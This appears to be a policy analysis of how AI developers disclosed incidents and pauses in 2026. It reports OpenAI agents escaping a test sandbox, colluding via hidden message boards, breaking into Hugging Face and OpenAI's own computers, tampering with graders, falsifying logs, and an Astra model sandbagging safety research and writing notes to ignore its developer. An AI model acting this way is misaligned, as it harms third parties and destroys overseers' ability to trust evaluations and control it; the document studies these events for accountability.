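| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows how the company controls its staff and models | Companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

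They would start with four disclosures that they think have large benefits and few drawbacks. A company would describe what worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, and what safeguards it uses. It would also report what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how. That share would be especially useful because readers could track whether people were gradually handing the work over to models.

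Maheshwari and colleagues propose that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a risk report arguing that this use is safe. The developer would give regulators most information about threats from insiders in confidence. Under either proposal, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview around February 24. California's confidential summaries might have informed a few officials, but they follow a three-month schedule, and Mythos Preview went from first internal use to announcement in six weeks.

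Reporting on every significant change could be burdensome. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies might rush the work, and also worry that developers could treat the list as the most they need to disclose. Their list covers who can use an internal model but omits who approved its use and whether anyone objected.

### Separating the danger from the decision

Someone trying to repeat the December discovery would want to know which algorithm was weak, what mathematical idea the researchers had used and what sort of model had found it. The name of the committee that approved the joint statement would be almost no help. With Mythos Preview, precise descriptions of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but they could not locate those flaws from the total of 23,019 issues or from a sentence explaining who had decided to restrict the model.

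A company can also publish its standard for judging a danger without describing the danger. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic could publish the four scores without explaining how the jailbreak works. Similarly, in April it could have described the safeguards a Mythos-class model would need for general release. Readers could then have compared that standard with what Anthropic released in June.

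Developers can usually disclose internal disagreement safely in outline. If two of seven people on a committee had wanted to hold Fable 5 back for another month, publishing that count would have shown the public that the decision was close without helping a hacker.

There is still a good case for withholding more than the technical details. A discovery can become easier to repeat once people know it is possible. Every capable research group could learn from the December announcements that widely used cryptography had weaknesses and that AI could find them. Each further fact narrows the search, and facts that look harmless separately may reveal a great deal together. The dates, for example, could help a rival work out which generation of models was good enough to find the weaknesses.

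Information about a decision can also contain technical clues. Suppose a security chief objected to the joint statement because banks would need two more years to replace their systems. Publishing the objection would suggest which systems to attack. A list of the people who know the method would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Staff might also argue less frankly if they expected their objections to appear in a newspaper. If the exact threshold for restricting a model were public, a developer, or a model that recognises tests, might try to stay just below it.

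These arguments justify leaving some things vague for a time. A company could name a committee without naming its members, and give the number of objections without their content. A regulator or trusted reviewer could read the full record and tell the public whether the company had withheld anything only to avoid embarrassment. For the cryptography findings, keeping the algorithms and methods secret seems justified while people replace the vulnerable systems. Disclosing whether the companies or the government had the final say seems less likely to help an attacker.

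The details may also have to stay secret for years. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and then publish the details, but users can't patch a mathematical weakness in an algorithm. They have to replace the algorithm, and Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. When secrecy lasts that long, there should be a record that someone can check afterwards. Companies could publish a digital fingerprint of each dated internal memo now, using a method that the discoveries do not affect, and release the memos later. Readers could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the memos, though not that they were complete or true. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing the withheld details or reviewing whether to keep them secret.

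## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. It published several accounts of the attack over the following weeks and let outside researchers examine part of the evidence and write their own report. Outsiders can therefore compare OpenAI's first statements with what it and others said later.

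### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the attack happened during an internal test of hacking ability. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. It had not given them open access to the internet, but they found a way around that restriction. They then broke into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and one that OpenAI described as "an even more capable pre-release model".

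On July 28 OpenAI added seven bullet points, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted with the detailed account Hugging Face had just published. OpenAI now said the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted the details of the attack released so the rest of the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

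OpenAI published a much fuller account on August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report. The table combines dates from this account and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal software store | OpenAI |
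| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access | OpenAI |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the software store | OpenAI and METR |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation | OpenAI and METR |
| July 7 | OpenAI approves the restart of its experiments | METR |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board | OpenAI and METR |
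| July 10–11 | Agents find credentials for Hugging Face accounts and break into its servers | OpenAI and METR |
| July 12 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment | METR |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | METR |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, and a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |

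In the weeks before July 7, OpenAI missed its best chance to prevent the attack. One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They closed the security hole they had found, which also erased the agents' messages, and the tests restarted. Within a day, agents were exchanging messages again. Restarting the tests was an internal safety decision, whether or not anyone involved saw it that way. In its summary, OpenAI explained what the leaders had missed but did not say who approved the restart.

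OpenAI also had a system that monitors a model's chain of thought. The company was already using it on many training runs but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the system would have worked in July, because OpenAI had since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack.

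Under a rule OpenAI published for future incidents, staff should pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The events of July 19

After Hugging Face shut them out, some agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. By July 19 they had full administrator access to a cluster of research computers. OpenAI's security alert came that day, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on July 20.

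OpenAI's July 21 statement said that the models had moved through its "research testing environment" to reach the internet, but it did not mention the takeover of the cluster. In its July 28 update, the company said it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have meant activity against other companies, but a reader would have been unlikely to guess from that sentence that agents had taken administrator control of OpenAI's own computers nine days earlier.

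In early August, OpenAI described the takeover in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and it dated each step in the August 26 summary. According to an OpenAI passage that Mowshowitz quoted in November in *AI #195*, five agents had built on the work of others to run commands on the research computers, change the settings of evaluations and retrieve private grading code. Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, so this part of the incident may matter more for safety than the theft of data from Hugging Face.

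### METR's six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the attack together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation therefore did not cover the warning signs in May, the takeover on July 19, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. This meant METR could check OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour but not of its own conduct.

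The investigators interviewed OpenAI's researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also read transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, which would be valuable to OpenAI's competitors. But they could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

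OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On August 3, the investigators asked for a more complete set but said they could publish without one if they described the gap. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would take a long time.

To measure the gap, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, which brought their coverage to a little over 90 percent.

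The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the extra data, that some agents had falsified entries in their own activity logs. If METR had published after the second visit, its report would have honestly described the agents' attempts to tamper with their records but missed that some had succeeded.

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave the bulk of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR reports that these copies tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators checked samples by hand and found no deliberate lies, but they were not confident they would have noticed any. Their count of the attackers came from this kind of automated reading, so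 it should be taken as a good guide to the scale of the attack rather than an exact number.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also cut some figures and background on how it had trained and used the research model. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report marked a cut. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing, which they cannot do with a summary that a company writes about itself.

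METR disclosed another source of pressure, which was that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. The investigators wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. OpenAI did hand over more data than it had first planned, but METR lacked the agency's power to demand evidence.

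### What the agents wanted

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test required each agent to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to produce the right text without breaking into anything.

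But the agents had read the published paper about the test and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the text by cheating. They therefore started large joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

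The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around an expected check on how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the text.

In July, OpenAI had described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test, but METR found that the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal the answers. This matters for safety because a copied answer makes one result wrong, which a developer can often fix by replacing the question. If models learn to study and manipulate the system that grades them, the developer can no longer trust the grades.

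OpenAI accepted part of this in August, writing that many agents had kept attacking Hugging Face days after they found the right text, because they were thinking about the scorer. But it still named the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It added as evidence that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks before the incident, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

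METR's findings on concealment are partly reassuring. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but all those METR noticed were small experiments. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, they said they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. But agents did try to look innocent to Hugging Face, for example by labelling a malicious change to its code as a routine diagnostic. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

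OpenAI's summary quotes several agents that refused to take part because they thought the attack was unethical. But METR reports that of the 533 agents that were on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took off, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many of those that joined recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task.

The main phase of the attack ended suddenly at about 1:30 a.m. GMT on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped. METR could not establish why, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down before they had used up their allotted computing. The agents might have got much further if they had run for another day.

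OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it "might be the last one we get".

### The German wiki

Ten days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed another incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that almost nobody had edited for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published their findings and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

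The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. If so, they probably knew by about the time they published the August account.

Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, although European law might have. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the European deadline or reported only after the researchers had exposed the incident. It is also unclear whether a deadline applied. The Next Web points out that the European code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

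### OpenAI's deadlines for publishing incidents

In mid-2026 OpenAI said in a survey that it had no written duty to notify any outside body about incidents. This seems to conflict with the Frontier Governance Framework it had published in May, which has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. The company may have meant incidents too small to meet the legal definition.

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set deadlines for the company to disclose cases of misalignment. Under the procedure Fried and Sabin describe, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI will publish the case within six business days if the reviewers judge it ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI expects to use that track mostly for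 complex cases that involve other organisations. Legal duties, security concerns and the need to let others fix a flaw first can also delay the details, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. If the reviewers overrule an employee who thinks a case should be public, the employee can appeal to senior leaders.

The six- and twelve-day limits would probably not have applied to the two incidents that led to the framework, the attack on Hugging Face and the German wiki, because both involved outside organisations. OpenAI's tightest deadlines are for problems that stay inside the company. They are still useful, because outsiders are least likely to discover those problems.

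A deadline in days also means little without a starting point. Fried and Sabin describe a limit that depends on the track, which suggests that the count starts once reviewers have chosen one. A case could then wait in review for weeks before the count starts. Starting the count when an employee flags the case would give reviewers a reason to hurry. An outsider checking whether OpenAI kept its promise after a later incident would need to know when someone flagged the incident, when reviewers chose a track, and when OpenAI published it.

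OpenAI released six cases with the framework and described them as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened in October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both statements can be true if OpenAI discovered that case long after it happened. A promise to publish quickly after discovery does not cover incidents that nobody has noticed.

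Some of the cases resembled what had happened in July. Agents in separate training runs had used OpenAI's software store as a message board, and others had put a workbook on public websites for one another despite instructions to use only local files. One model looked for other people's exposed access keys and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real figures. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing the cases voluntarily because the industry had no common standards. Chen blamed weak security controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected.

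### Adverse findings the companies published themselves

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus were similar, though the company found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI, however, concluded that some of its agents had stopped thinking about their tasks and were gathering access and information for the group. Tests of hacking ability reached real systems at both companies, so poor security at OpenAI alone cannot explain the problem. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

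In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on safety research. Anthropic had earlier listed this danger first among the six ways Claude Mythos Preview could cause harm inside an organisation, but at the time the company had to estimate how likely it was.

The report on Astra is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's statements about Hugging Face or the wiki. OpenAI could not have kept either of those incidents secret, because Hugging Face had already gone public in July and outside researchers published first about the wiki in September. Hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered that Astra was doing poor safety research. OpenAI gave customers and regulators a reason to worry about one of its most important models when it could probably have said nothing. Still, the company chose which findings to publish, and outsiders cannot know from one frank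 report how many others it has withheld.

### California's lawsuit and the European Commission

California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16 and still has to prove its allegations. Both sides can use the document that OpenAI published in August. The state can point out that a team saw warning signs in late May, that the company did not run its monitoring on these tests, and that it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". OpenAI can point to its statements that it had tested the isolated environment beforehand, that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and that no human directed their dangerous actions. The strength of that defence depends partly on how much the company should have foreseen after the agents had already got onto the internet in May.

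The lawsuit may make companies less frank. OpenAI's lawyers now have to deal with the company's voluntary admissions, and lawyers at other developers will have noticed. But a lawsuit can also reveal documents that a company would never publish, as Musk's case against OpenAI did. If California's case reaches that stage, the state could ask who approved the restart on July 7, and whether anyone told that person what the other team had seen in May. METR had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI handled the incident.

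The European Commission, which was reportedly preparing its own investigation in early December, knows when it received OpenAI's report about the German wiki. It could settle whether the company reported on time by publishing that date.

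## Promises to pause development and the pauses of 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. In it, the company promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026, but both it and OpenAI held back some of their training later that year.

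### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework lets a company decide how to respond to a bad test result before it has a launch date to meet. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic set the self-copying threshold at a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks that tested basic skills such as acquiring resources.

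Anthropic planned to repeat its tests during training each time a model's "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. The company tried to design tests that would show warning signs at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would gain a dangerous ability. If the ability would appear at 600 units, for example, the tests should show warning signs from 100. A test at 99 units might show none, but the next would come at 396, still well short of 600.

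After a warning, the next step depended on whether Anthropic had built the level 3 protections, mainly security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights.

1. If the protections were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy with the board's approval, and resume.
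4. If the model really was close to level 3, training would stay paused until the protections were in place.
5. If the model had already passed level 3, staff would lock down its weights, and executives would consider deleting them.

The pause in the second step was automatic, but the third step depended on the company's judgement. While an expensive training run was paused, Anthropic would have been deciding whether its own test was wrong.

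In October 2024 Anthropic weakened its self-copying threshold. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold became a "checkpoint" that called for further evaluation but no longer automatically triggered stronger protections. The company had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require them. That conclusion may well have been correct, since Anthropic had already written in 2023 that a level 3 model was unlikely to survive for long in the real world. But outsiders could not know whether Anthropic would have made the same change if its models had been nowhere near the threshold.

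### The promise of 2023 and version 3.0

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the framework. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

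In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. The policy allowed for one exception, an extreme emergency in which an actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. It could also revise the policy at any time, and it later warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

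Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced it on February 24, 2026, the day the company began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally. The new version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations included the stricter safety standards, but Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

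Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said it could no longer specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. Version 3.0 therefore calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of protections.

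The argument about rivals is reasonable if they are close behind and careless. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", and gave up the promise because it expected to need the freedom later. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI's reading of its own framework, included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises. A promise to stop is most useful to the public when the developer has a lot to lose by stopping, which is usually when competitors are close, and version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to continue in that situation.

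Anthropic replaced the old promise with three kinds of disclosure and review. It publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a report on its models' risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. It must also get an outside review if a report both covers a model that could greatly speed up research and has redactions that would keep readers from judging the company's conclusions.

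The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether to continue training or deployment. If their case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic must then also publish what it knows about its competitors and how this affected its decision. Anthropic no longer promises to stop, but the public is more likely to learn why it went ahead.

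Anthropic also keeps its legal commitments out of this policy and in a separate "frontier compliance framework". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. California can fine large developers that don't follow their published frameworks, which gives companies a reason to put their more ambitious promises in another document. Calvin complained that the compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment, and that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker document of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both the compliance framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

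### Clauses about competitors

In December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Amazon, Naver and xAI had set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and Cohere had set no conditions for either.

In 2025, three of the companies that did promise to halt development also made their restraint depend on what competitors did. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It said it would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it announced the change publicly, and its safeguards remained stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind had written in February that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

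Meta included the comparison in its thresholds, which depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. It promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger.

Suppose a rival gives away a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and each company has an equally capable model almost ready. OpenAI could relax its safeguards after announcing the change, but would have to keep them stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind could cite the rival's behaviour as a reason not to follow its protocols. Meta might not need an exception, because its model would no longer be unique and so might not cross the threshold. Anthropic, under version 3.0, would have to analyse the rival in its risk report and get the board's approval if it used the rival's release to justify its decision.

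OpenAI's clause offers the most protection of the four because it limits how far the company can lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. But the clause still lets OpenAI lower its standards because of that rival, and if the rival has no safeguards, even very weak ones at OpenAI would meet the requirement to be stricter.

Anthropic also wrote clauses that could require it to slow down. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with highly capable models can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July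 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Applying these clauses requires information that companies usually keep secret. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption from competition law that would let AI companies share information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats. The exemption could help Anthropic learn whether its rivals are safe enough to trigger its promise, but it would not necessarily let the companies agree on how fast to train.

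### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and its two pauses

eWeek reported that OpenAI's models reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework in August 2026. At the lower "High" threshold, the framework requires strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The April 2025 version of the framework was stricter and required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

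Good outside evidence supports OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network. It thought the result supported the rating. The tests confirm the models' capabilities, but they cannot show whether OpenAI's safeguards during training were adequate.

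On August 18, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. The pause affected the company's largest planned run but not all training, and ten days after the announcement OpenAI began training a much more powerful model. An outsider who heard only that OpenAI had "paused training" would therefore have been misled, though the new run may have been consistent with the framework if the model was still far from the Critical threshold or if OpenAI had already specified the necessary safeguards.

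OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that its strongest models continually tested the barriers. It had also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

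The second pause makes the first look less successful, because a model got past its restrictions about a month after OpenAI tightened network access in August. But OpenAI responded with a broader pause and described specific controls that an outside evaluator could test.

Both pauses followed security failures, so they are fairly weak evidence that OpenAI would slow development for the sake of safety. Any company might take an insecure system offline while fixing it, if only to protect its own property. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models for 11 days, which suggests more caution than that, unless the same weakness affected all of them.

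### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next models from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and he did not cite any incident as the cause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement in full.

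Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will delay its next model beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse, and this has delayed some launches. It has already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

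The table compares the four slowdowns.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, pretraining | Anthropic, releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face | A research model gained limited internet access | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | A need for better misuse classifiers |
| Scope | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next generation | General release of new frontier models |
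| Length | Two weeks | September 20 to October 1 | At least six weeks, from November to January | No end date |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic ("we") | Anthropic |
| Disclosure | August 18 | Described in a November post | November 30 | November 30 |
| Condition for resuming, or changes made | Tighter network access and permissions | No live internet access in frontier training; central stop system | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Better classifiers |
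| Evidence offered | OpenAI's and METR's reports on the attack | OpenAI's description of its new controls | Amodei's essay | Amodei's essay |

Amodei did not say who he meant by "we". Under version 3.0, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development plans, so he was probably one of the people who decided.

The February version of Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay. A few weeks earlier, the company had said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is also its test for a highly capable model. But it could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, because Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. It also could not easily show that all its competitors had the danger under control, since OpenAI's chief scientist had written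 in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring sufficiently. Anthropic therefore appears to have delayed by choice, and it could also have chosen to end the delay.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and the offering raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors learned about the delay 11 days later. Amodei wrote that the company had decided "recently", which could mean before or after the sale. If Anthropic had already decided, people bought its shares without knowing about a delay that its chief executive considered very substantial, and some of them might argue that the prospectus should have mentioned it. The timing also counts against the cynical explanation that Anthropic announced the delay to attract buyers to the offering, because the sale was already over.

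### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the abilities of later models. He presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step toward a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

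The two-week wait gives staff time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Anthropic had allowed only 24 hours for this with Mythos Preview. But the new rule restricts only the new model's use in capability research, so the company could still use the model for safety work during the wait and continue using older models for capability research.

How far the wait sets Anthropic back depends on how much better the new model is. If researchers could work twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, they would do 14 days of work during the 14-day wait instead of 28, measured at the old model's pace. With the new model, they could make up the missing 14 days of work in 7, so the wait would set them back by about a week.

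Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85, when he thinks the driver should stop. Constantin reports that the waiting period may grow longer.

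### The cost of a delay and the difficulty of checking it

A costly signal is an act that would be a large sacrifice for someone who did not mean it. Amodei made this kind of case for the pretraining delay, writing that six weeks was "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. He added that even the American lead over Chinese models is limited, since it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

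The argument works only if Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use the time and chips for later stages of their training. In that case the delay would have slowed Anthropic very little. Alder, the hypothetical developer that was short of chips, could have made a similar announcement.

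Another commenter expected someone inside the company to expose a fake pause. This is a fair point, because the people who plan training runs would know the original schedule, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. An insider could easily expose an invented delay. It would be much harder to expose a delay with several causes, such as slow chip deliveries and unfinished security work, if Amodei mentioned only the ones related to safety.

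How much Anthropic gave up by delaying also depends on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's two pauses added up to about 25 days, although the first was partial. If Anthropic knew that its closest rival had lost several weeks, it could delay with less fear of falling behind. Better security for model weights also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, which may have offset part of the loss from delaying.

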